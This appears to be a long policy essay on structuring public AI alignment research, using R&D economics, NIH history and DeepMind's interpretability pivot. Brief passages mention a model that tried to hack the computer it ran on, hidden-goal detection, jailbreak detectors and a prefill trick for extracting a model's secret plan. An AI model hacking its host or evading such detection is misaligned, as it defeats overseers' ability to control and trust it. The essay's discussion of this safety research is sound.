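A funder can start several projects and stop paying for the unpromising ones early. According to *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, parallel work may be a very good strategy if early work can remove much of the uncertainty. Suppose a full project costs £1 million, and the first £200,000 of work shows whether its technique is viable. Funding six techniques in full would cost £6 million. Starting all six and continuing only with the viable ones would cost £3.1 million on average, with the same 0.74 chance of success. But if the early test wrongly rejected a quarter of the viable techniques, the chance would fall to 0.62.

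Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. For example, if success is worth 100 times the cost of an independent attempt, a funder should buy six attempts when each has a 50% chance of success, and 14 when each has a 20% chance. Any further attempt would cost more than the expected value it adds. But if each attempt had less than a 1% chance, none would be worth funding at all.

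Research groups that each decide for themselves whether to start a project may start too many. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is justified because it raises the chance of success, but competing companies can still duplicate too much. Suppose that success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt and each attempt has an independent 20% chance. Four attempts would be best for society. But if the groups compete for the whole prize and each is equally likely to win it, as many as eight can expect to cover their costs, because part of what each new group expects to win would otherwise have gone to another group.

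### Placing the teams in centers

A problem center with six teams can put two on each of three techniques, which gives it a 0.66 chance of success. Its director can do this without negotiating with anyone, and can move people when a technique isn't working. But a director who trained in interpretability may hire six interpretability teams, which lowers the center's chance to 0.39, the same as a technique center's.

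With 18 teams, three techniques and three problems, three problem centers could put two teams on each combination of technique and problem, and so could three technique centers. Either way, each problem would have a 0.66 chance of being solved, and the country could expect to solve about two of the three.

Each structure fails differently when the centers don't coordinate. If all three technique centers decide that hidden goals are the most exciting problem and send everyone there, that problem has a 0.78 chance of being solved and the other two have none. Even if each center picked one problem at random, at least one problem would have no teams in seven cases out of nine. Problem centers ensure that every problem has a team, but they may all pick the same fashionable technique. If that technique is useless for all three problems, which in this example happens 60% of the time, the country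 would solve none of them.

Someone therefore needs to watch for problems that technique centers neglect and techniques that problem centers neglect. The funder is well placed to do this because it sees every center's plans. Each year, it could publish a grid of techniques and problems showing how many teams work on each combination, and offer extra money for work on combinations that have none.

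### Letting credit spread researchers out

Researchers also make their own choices, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambition can spread them across approaches better than pure devotion to the truth. As the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarize the point, scientists who want fame may make science more successful than those who only want to be right.

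Suppose ten researchers must choose between two methods, exactly one of which is right. Everyone agrees that method A has a 70% chance of being right and method B has a 30% chance. If all ten work on A because it is more likely to be right, there is a 30% chance that the field never finds the answer. But if the researchers on the successful method share the credit equally, each person on a crowded method can expect little of it, so some will prefer to work on B for a larger share of a less likely success.

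Suppose each researcher on the right method has an independent 50% chance of finding the answer. With these illustrative numbers, which are not Kitcher's, seven people settle on A and three on B, and nobody gains by switching. The field then finds the answer 96% of the time, compared with 70% when everyone works on A. The best possible split, six and four, would raise the chance only to 97%. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued that science's practice of crediting whoever makes a discovery first also encourages a useful variety of methods.

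The argument depends on researchers getting credit for solving the problem. In practice, they also get credit from citations, and a popular technique has more people to cite them, whether or not it works. A young researcher who joins the larger group could easily have a better career than one who joins the three people working on B.

Changing methods also takes time, and a learning theorist who decides that interpretability is neglected may need years to become good at it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science help determine how researchers spread out across approaches, and that training and recruitment matter because researchers are hard to move between them. If Viola is right, a government influences the balance of approaches most when it decides which PhD places to fund, several years before the students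 start work in a center.

Kitcher's argument assumes that scientists freely choose what to work on, but a public center's staff mostly work on what the center will pay for. Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor*, notes that critics have faulted such models for leaving out how science funding works, so their usefulness for policy remains an open question. The models are still a good reason not to judge a minority approach by how few people choose it, since in the example three researchers on B is close to the right number.

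### Whether centers should share everything at once

Teams that start with different techniques may soon end up using the same ones. If they see every result immediately, they can all drop a good method because of early bad luck, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used computer simulations and found that, in some contexts, a community of scientists was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's experimental results. It was also slower, and Zollman found this trade-off to be robust.

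Suppose five centers each test a new oversight method five times. The old method works half the time, and the new one works 60% of the time. A center drops the new method if it fails in most of the tests the center knows about. If the centers pool their results, they all see the same 25 tests, and there is a 15% chance that all five drop the new method. If they work separately, each has a 32% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all five do is only 0.3%. Pooling therefore makes each center less likely to drop the better method, but makes it much more likely that all five do.

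The advantage of working separately depends heavily on the model's settings. If each center ran 100 tests instead of five, the pooled results would mislead everyone only a few times in a million, and keeping the centers apart would mostly slow them down. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner varied the settings of Zollman's model and similar ones in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), and found that the benefit of less communication did not hold across them. They argue that only robust results should guide real communities, and call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation."

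That is a strong argument against telling alignment centers to keep their results from each other, especially as withholding results also leads to accidental duplication. But funders can keep some variety in other ways. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems work by preserving a range of solutions for longer. One is people's ordinary reluctance to change what they are doing, which a funder doesn't have to pay for.

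Timing may matter more than the total amount of communication. In *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, Stafford describes an experiment in which people who saw each other's answers explored too little, although everyone benefited when somebody found a good answer. Groups that saw the answers only every third round seemed to avoid the problem and keep the benefit, because members explored by themselves and then copied what worked. Centers could similarly write down their plans before seeing each other's early results, then share everything on a fixed date. They would have to include failures, since a center that hears only about successes will repeat other people's mistakes.

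### Benefits outside the funded problem

The six-team example treats a failed attempt as worthless, but work that fails at one problem can help with another. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the NIH and its disease institutes.

The NIH also divides the work by science. Its 27 institutes and centers, the columns of the grid, each have their own budget from Congress. The rows are about 180 review committees, each made up of specialists who score proposals on a scientific topic such as cell signaling. The institute responsible for the disease then funds its proposals in order of rank until its money runs out.

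Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced what this money led to by linking grants to the papers they supported and then to company patents that cited those or similar papers. An area may attract money precisely because people expect a breakthrough, which would distort a simple comparison of areas with more and less funding. The researchers therefore looked at applications just above and just below each institute's cutoff, where success is largely luck. If ten applications from one combination of disease and science fell in this range, one would expect five to get funding. If seven did, the area had two grants' worth of extra money that had little to do with its prospects.

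An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents there. If the NIH had only paid for research that companies would have done anyway, the number of patents would not have risen. This is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about repeating AI companies' interpretability work, although AI companies may respond to public funding differently from drug companies.

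Azoulay and colleagues then split the patents by disease. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 patents for the institute's own disease and 2.2 for other diseases. A simpler statistical method gave 2.7 and 2.3. The share for other diseases is 61% by the first method and 46% by the second, with wide margins of error, and Azoulay and colleagues summarize it as "fully half." One reason is that much of the research is relevant to many diseases. For instance, the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, which could also help researchers who study aging.

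Institutes named for diseases produced a great deal that was useful elsewhere, which weakens a common argument for technique centers, that work organized by problem won't do so. But specialists in a science reviewed the institutes' proposals, and the institutes could fund research that was only potentially relevant to their missions. A center for hidden goals that had to show results on that problem every year might produce far fewer spillovers. The study also had no comparable institutes organized by technique, which might have produced more.

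Spillovers also change how much parallel work is worth funding. Suppose a project costs £1 million and has expected benefits of £700,000 for the center's own problem and another £700,000 for other problems. The project is worth £1.4 million to the country, but a center that counts only the benefits to its own problem will turn it down. A funder could correct this by paying part of the cost of projects that several centers expect to use.

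### When attempts become cheap

These calculations all depend on the cost of an attempt, and AI has made some kinds of attempt very cheap. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

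OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. By OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, two months earlier, OpenAI solved ten long-standing problems for about $2,000 in total. The average Alignment Project grant of roughly £450,000 would pay for at least 450 attempts at $1,000 each.

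Repeating a cheap attempt is different from trying a new approach. Suppose the model had tried each of the 4,000 problems once and solved 9.3% of them. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of being solved, ten independent attempts at each would solve 62% of them. But if the model were capable of solving only 10% of the problems, ten attempts at each would solve at most 10%. The first-attempt result fits both cases, so a funder would have to rerun a sample of the failures to find out which is closer to the truth.

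Results that take little effort to produce can also fail together. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. In the same release, the proof addressing Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, a famous open question, relies on two other new papers. If several alignment centers used the same AI model to generate ideas, they might share its blind spots even if their remits had nothing in common.

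In the six-team example, variety becomes more valuable when each team can make more attempts. Suppose AI lets each team try so many times that it always succeeds if its technique is viable. Six teams on one technique then have a 0.40 chance of success, up from 0.39. One team on each of six techniques has a 0.95 chance (1 − 0.6⁶), up from 0.74. AI assistants may also do work that a lone team lacked the people to do, which weakens the best argument for concentrating people.

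However, this assumes someone can recognize a success. Many of OpenAI's proofs came in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original question, but they don't have to check each step of a 200-page argument. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, raises the possibility that the system owes its success to working in "a verifiable domain" and would not do as well elsewhere.

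A proof checker like Lean can verify some alignment research, such as a theorem about when debate training leads to honest answers, though the theorem's assumptions may still not hold for real models. It can't verify most claims about trained models. If an AI assistant reports that a model has no hidden goals, no program can confirm the report line by line, and the assistant would report the same thing about a model that concealed its goals well.

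Suppose AI assistants propose 1,000 ways to detect hidden goals, ten of which work, and a quick test passes 90% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. About 58 will pass, but only nine of them will work. If a researcher needs a week to examine each one properly, checking them all will take more than a year. With ten times as many proposals, it would take more than a decade unless the test also improved.

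Where AI makes attempts this cheap, a public funder should spend less of its money on attempts and more on telling good results from bad. It could pay for better test models, for people who try to break promising methods, and for replication with fresh data. A problem center has a reason to build such tests, since it needs to know whether anything has solved its problem. Technique centers would need a shared set of tests, as DARPA's speech researchers had.

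## How centers become locked in and how they stop

A good test can show that a technique isn't working, but the center that uses the technique still has to act on the result. Suppose a center has spent £10 million on equipment for one method, and a rival method would cost £5 million to set up but produce results worth £2 million more a year. Switching is worthwhile if the center has more than two and a half years left to run. If it has less, it is right to keep the old method. The £10 million already spent shouldn't affect the decision, because the center can't get it back. A center is locked in if it keeps the old method for another ten years because of that £10 million.

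### How a worse technique can win

In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur showed how a group can end up with the worse of two technologies even though everyone in it makes a sensible choice. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that each use of a technology makes the next use cheaper or more valuable. In an illustration with numbers that are not Arthur's, a first project is worth 10 with technique A and 6 with technique B. Each A project raises the value of the next A project by 1, and each B project raises the value of the next B project by 3. The first team chooses A. The next team compares 11 with 6 and also chooses A, as does every later team. Ten projects with A are worth 145 in total, while ten with B would have been worth 195. If a funder had insisted on B, the total value would have been lower for the first four projects, equal after five and higher from then on.

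In Arthur's main version, people have different preferences and arrive in random order. Suppose each new researcher is equally likely to prefer technique A or B, values the preferred technique 5 points more, and gains 1 point for every researcher already using the technique they choose. Once one technique is six researchers ahead, even people who prefer the other will join it. It takes 36 arrivals on average to reach that lead. Which technique wins depends on who happened to come early, so the winner's popularity is weak evidence of its quality.

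The model assumes that people choose one at a time and don't plan ahead, but a funder can coordinate choices and plan ahead better than a crowd of researchers can. Economists disagree about how often lock-in happens. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, because they found little good evidence that the alternatives were better. Similarly, a center may have used one technique for 20 years because the technique is good.

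Research centers have several sources of increasing returns from staying with one technique. Equipment and software that suit it make the next project cheaper, and staff who spent years learning it train students in it. These are real advantages, and a center should consider them. Other sources make a technique look better without improving its results. A popular technique supplies most of the qualified reviewers, who are likely to think well of it, and a center's name can commit it to a method.

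A problem center can change techniques more easily, but it can get stuck on an old statement of its problem. Suppose a government sets up a center to catch models that lie in their written reasoning. If later models do most of their reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, the center could keep improving at a task that matters less each year. A center can also become locked into the set of test models it uses to measure progress. Each paper that reports a score on that set gives later researchers more reason to use it, so they can compare results. Replacing the set would make new scores incomparable with years of old ones, and the teams with the best scores would lose the most.

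### The Protein Structure Initiative

The Protein Structure Initiative, which the NIH ran from 2000 to 2015, shows what can happen to large public centers built around a technique. A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does. Biologists usually worked out these shapes one at a time, often by growing a crystal of the protein and passing X-rays through it. The initiative funded centers that used robots to handle many proteins at once. The plan was to sort proteins into families, find the shape of at least one member of each, and use computers to model the rest.

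The NIH spent well over $700 million on the program, and its centers solved more than 6,000 structures. This was a success by the centers' own measure, but many biologists had little use for the results. The centers had chosen proteins to cover as many families as possible, not because anyone was studying them. Their methods also worked best on proteins that were easy to make and crystallize, many of them from bacteria. In 2007, an outside panel concluded that the large centers were not a cost-effective way to help biomedical research, and the biochemist Gregory Petsko argued that the program should end.

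In 2010 the NIH changed the program's aim instead. It paired the centers with biologists who had particular questions and could propose proteins to study, so centers organized around a technique had to start working on problems that other people chose. In 2013 the NIH decided not to renew the program, and it closed in 2015, eight years after the panel's criticism.

Some of that delay looks like lock-in. The robots and trained staff already existed, so repurposing them was cheaper than starting again, as Arthur's model predicts. But the NIH also had good reason to find out whether the centers would be more useful once biologists chose the proteins, and it had to give researchers time to finish their work.

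The best argument for the program is that its tools and data remained useful after it closed. Ordinary laboratories adopted some of its methods for producing and crystallizing proteins, and its structures went into a public database. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in that database, and in 2020 it began predicting many protein shapes with high accuracy. The program had supplied only about 4% of those structures, though they were probably more informative than average because it had aimed to cover new protein families. Its goal had been to make most structures obtainable from a protein's genetic sequence, and AlphaFold largely achieved this with a completely different technique five years after the program closed.

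The 2007 panel may still have been right. AlphaFold might have worked nearly as well without the initiative's 4%, and ordinary laboratories would also have solved structures with the same money. But the panel reviewed the initiative in its seventh year, so it could not have counted a benefit that arrived in year 20.

### What sparse autoencoders could and couldn't do

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction much faster. It had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for interpreting a model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains, two artificial neurons firing together might mean "cat", while one of them firing with a third might mean "chair". This lets a model represent many more concepts than it has neurons,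 but makes its activations hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list made up almost entirely of zeros, then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the long list, or component, will stand for one concept. The version that DeepMind's team developed trains the second network to minimize

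error in the rebuilt activations + λ × number of active components,

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation. The team kept reducing the error, but nobody knew how small it had to be before the tool became useful. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls learning little from the first half of 2024.

A tool's score could even rise while the tool gets worse. Researchers often ask another AI to describe what each component responds to, then average how well the descriptions work. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 components each respond to one rare pair of words, which is easy to describe, while the other 1,000 account for almost all the activity and no one can interpret them. If the easy descriptions all work and the others all fail, the average is 90%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team pointed out this flaw and recommended giving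 more weight to components that are active more often.

In March 2025 they published a practical test of detectors for harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 model. They wanted the detectors to work even if the user disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous sentence into capital letters.

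The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. They compared this approach with a linear probe, which uses a single direction in the original activations and needs no autoencoder.

| Detector | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
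|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect (1.0) | Perfect (1.0) | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| About 20 autoencoder components | Good fit | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |
| One autoencoder component | Poor fit | Worse than the probe | Worse than the probe |

A score of 1.0 means that the detector ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to throw away useful information. A linear probe using the rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones, so testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the problem.

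The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data, a use it hadn't planned to test. One component that separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences, which also improved the data for the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have outperformed the probe, since "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

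One bad result would have been weak grounds for stopping, but other studies also found problems with sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that detectors built from autoencoders rarely beat simpler ones across many datasets, and that simple methods could also find faults in the data. Two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, so it was not fully independent of DeepMind's own study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

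In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that autoencoders are worse at acting on concepts researchers already know about and better at discovering ones they don't. Nanda came to much the same view. Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model fits this view. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers used an autoencoder to investigate why the model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found components related to security risks and to persisting after failure. When they blocked the security risk components, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognize what it shouldn't do. The autoencoder was useful for suggesting an explanation, but blocking the components it found was not a safe way to control the model.

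Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give sparse autoencoders lower priority but not abandon them, and suggested that the whole field had overinvested in them. By then the team had spent a little over a year on the technique, which was still popular.

### The argument over proxy tasks

In December 2025 the team applied the lesson to its research in general. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then choosing a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, a proxy task could be to suppress that behavior in a current model. A proxy task can also test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives users could predict which small change to a prompt will make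 the model stop.

The team's two-week limit also applies to projects that begin with curiosity. By the deadline, the insight should help with some proxy task. If it doesn't, the researcher can set a single extension before moving on. This guards against lock-in for individual projects because they end by default unless the researcher decides to continue.

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who raised the examples of Newton and Darwin against the team, objects both to the ten-year limit and to asking how each project will make a difference. Ngo thinks both steer people away from deep discoveries. Ngo wants more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether an alignment method will work. Engineering can reduce risk without this understanding, but only with some luck. Ngo also worries that a project to stop models acting differently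 in tests could become a way to produce evidence to persuade politicians, which would not make any model more aligned.

Rohin Shah, who leads alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe. Ngo then clarified that much of the criticism was aimed at other parts of the field, which were less principled than pragmatic interpretability. They still disagree about whether many modest improvements reliably reduce the danger. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

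*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the history of glass. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers sold spectacles, which were practical and changed many lives. In 1609 Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a better telescope, impressed the city's senators by spotting distant ships, and then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use. The story supports Ngo only up to a point. A reader objected that Galileo was already trying to answer a great question, whether the Earth moved around the Sun, and Bau agreed and revised the text. Galileo had something like a North Star, though nobody would have funded it as a way to improve shipping.

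The team takes this objection seriously and wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. Its argument is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on. Because researchers enjoy basic science, the team expects that too many already choose it. This is plausible, but a government would overcorrect if it moved every public center toward practical tasks for the same reason.

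The opposite danger is that a proxy task stops tracking the goal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximize it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models that admit in their reasoning that they are lying. It could score very well and still miss every competent liar. A commenter described a less obvious case. Researchers can sometimes get a secret out of a model by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model finish it. This method does best on current models, but it could be among the first to fail because a more capable model may recognize the trick.

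The team recommends regularly looking for how a proxy could mislead, and replacing it when it no longer tracks the goal. This is good advice, but the people best placed to notice a misleading proxy are often those whose results depend on it. The advice also leaves open how much evidence should be enough to drop a proxy.

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability judged this way will do poorly at both practical tasks and understanding. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but researchers have to compete on a practical score with methods that take less, so they drop work that improves understanding without improving the score. The team partly addresses this by including tests of understanding. Whether those tests survive could depend on who funds the work. A company's safety team works alongside product engineers, while a public center could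 commit to funding a few projects judged only on what they explain.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, argues directly for the goal the team gave up, which is to understand neural networks completely. It compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what the program is doing. Full understanding would also be more likely to apply to future models, or at least to warn researchers before a safety method failed.

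According to the essay, this ambitious research can measure its progress too. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behavior in a language model with a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behavior. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers trained models to work in simpler steps and could explain similar behaviors with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI built these models to be easy to understand, and nobody had yet shown that the approach would explain the large models people use. Even so, according to the essay, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

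One critic replied that complete understanding is impossible because a model contains too much detail for any person to grasp, and that pursuing partial understanding would be hard to distinguish from DeepMind's current work. The critic still wanted the ambitious work to continue as one of several approaches. OpenAI researchers are currently pursuing complete understanding, while DeepMind works on practical tasks.

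### Results since the change

In 2025 the linear probe was only the simple method that the autoencoder was supposed to beat. A year later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the interpretability team had helped put probes into Google's defenses against misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks more than a dozen people at Google who worked on adding them. Probes are simple in theory, but installing them meant changing many parts of the system that runs Gemini. Google's safety framework had helped by getting work on defenses started well before the company needed them.

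The team also investigates whether a model's suspicious behavior reflects harmful intent, and has built agents that show how a change in training alters a model's behavior. Other alignment projects at DeepMind already use these agents. The team has also kept its expertise in sparse autoencoders. Its Gemma Scope 2 release gives outside researchers a new set of them for the Gemma 3 models, so those who still believe in the technique can continue without paying to train their own.

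Some newer work prepares for models that no longer reason in words. DiffusionGemma, an experimental text model, does more of its computation in a form people can't read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) first estimated that it did 28.6 times as much step-by-step computation between readable states as the ordinary Gemma 4 model. Yet DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of whether its outputs helped people monitor it. A center whose remit was "monitor written reasoning" would need both results to decide whether its problem had changed.

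These results make the change of direction look sensible, at least for work that can help within a year or two. They come from DeepMind's own account, and nobody knows what the same people would have found if they had spent the time on autoencoders or on complete understanding. Ngo's objection concerns discoveries that might take a decade, so it is too early to judge it by these results.

It is easier to learn from how the team stopped than from whether it was right to stop. Its members kept their jobs, and their skills, such as working with activations and testing explanations, were useful for other problems. They cared little whether people still called the work "mechanistic interpretability". If the staff of a free-standing center for sparse autoencoders had reached the same conclusion in March 2025, they might have had to choose between publishing it and keeping the center open.

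### Ways to stop and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a fixed end date, like NSF's ten-year limit on centers or the closing date of a DARPA program. The center closes without anyone having to judge its work or admit failure. But a fixed date also ends good work, and short terms leave proportionally less time for research. If a center needs two years to hire and equip itself and loses its last year while staff look for other jobs, starting and stopping take up 30% of a ten-year term and 60% of a five-year one. The date also has to be believable. The Protein Structure Initiative had five-year phases and the NIH renewed it twice, so each end date worked more like a review.

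The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, part of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, plans to replace each of its main research areas after about 15 years while keeping the campus and its shared work on tools such as microscopes. An alignment institute could copy this by giving each research area a fixed term and keeping its computing, test models and software engineers. Fifteen years would be far too long for most of these areas, since whole generations of models are replaced within two years. Janelia also has a wealthy private funder that can keep a long commitment. None of its areas has yet run its full term, so nobody has seen how well it handles an ending.

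Outside reviewers can tell good work from bad, but they will sometimes keep a bad center open or close a good one. Suppose they visit a ten-year center in years two, four, six and eight. Each time, they have a 50% chance of closing a center that has stopped being worthwhile and a 10% chance of closing a good one. Only 6% of bad centers would survive all four reviews (0.5⁴), but a third of good ones would close early (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). With reviews only in years four and eight, 25% of bad centers would survive and 19% of good ones would close. A funder that cares more about rare breakthroughs should review less often and accept that it will pay for more failures.

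The choice of reviewers matters as much. Specialists in the center's technique can judge whether the work is competent, but not always whether anyone needs it. Biologists who might have used the Protein Structure Initiative's results could judge whether those results were useful, although some also wanted the money for their own laboratories. An alignment center would do best with a panel that includes specialists, auditors who might use the method, and someone who works on a rival technique. That person would also have an interest in the outcome, but a different one from the specialists'.

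Acting on a bad review is less painful when staff can move. A government could employ researchers through a national institute and assign them to centers, so that they kept their jobs if a center closed, much as professors at university centers keep their department posts. But people who expect to move may never learn a technique deeply, and expertise is hard to rebuild if the technique becomes promising again. DeepMind's team said it could imagine returning to sparse autoencoders if somebody solved the method's main problems. A center with 20 specialists in a method it stops using could pay two of them to maintain the tools and watch for such advances.

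Finally, a center can write down at the start what would make it stop. The rule should name a practical task, a simple rival method, a date and the person who will decide. A team starting on sparse autoencoders in January 2024 could have agreed to cut the work back by July unless its detectors matched linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. Judging by later evidence, that rule would have saved about eight months. But it would have missed the autoencoders' best use, which was discovery, because it tested only detection. A better rule would also have tested discovery, for example by measuring whether people with the tool found more unexpected faults in a dataset than people without it.

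A badly chosen rule can protect a center instead. The Protein Structure Initiative would easily have passed a rule that counted structures. Counting how many outside laboratories had used a structure within three years would have been closer to what its critics cared about, though it would still have missed AlphaFold. For a problem center, the rule should also cover when to replace the measure. If several teams score above 95% on the test models, or one team finds a way to score well without detecting hidden goals, an outside evaluator should replace the test models, even if the center wants to keep them.
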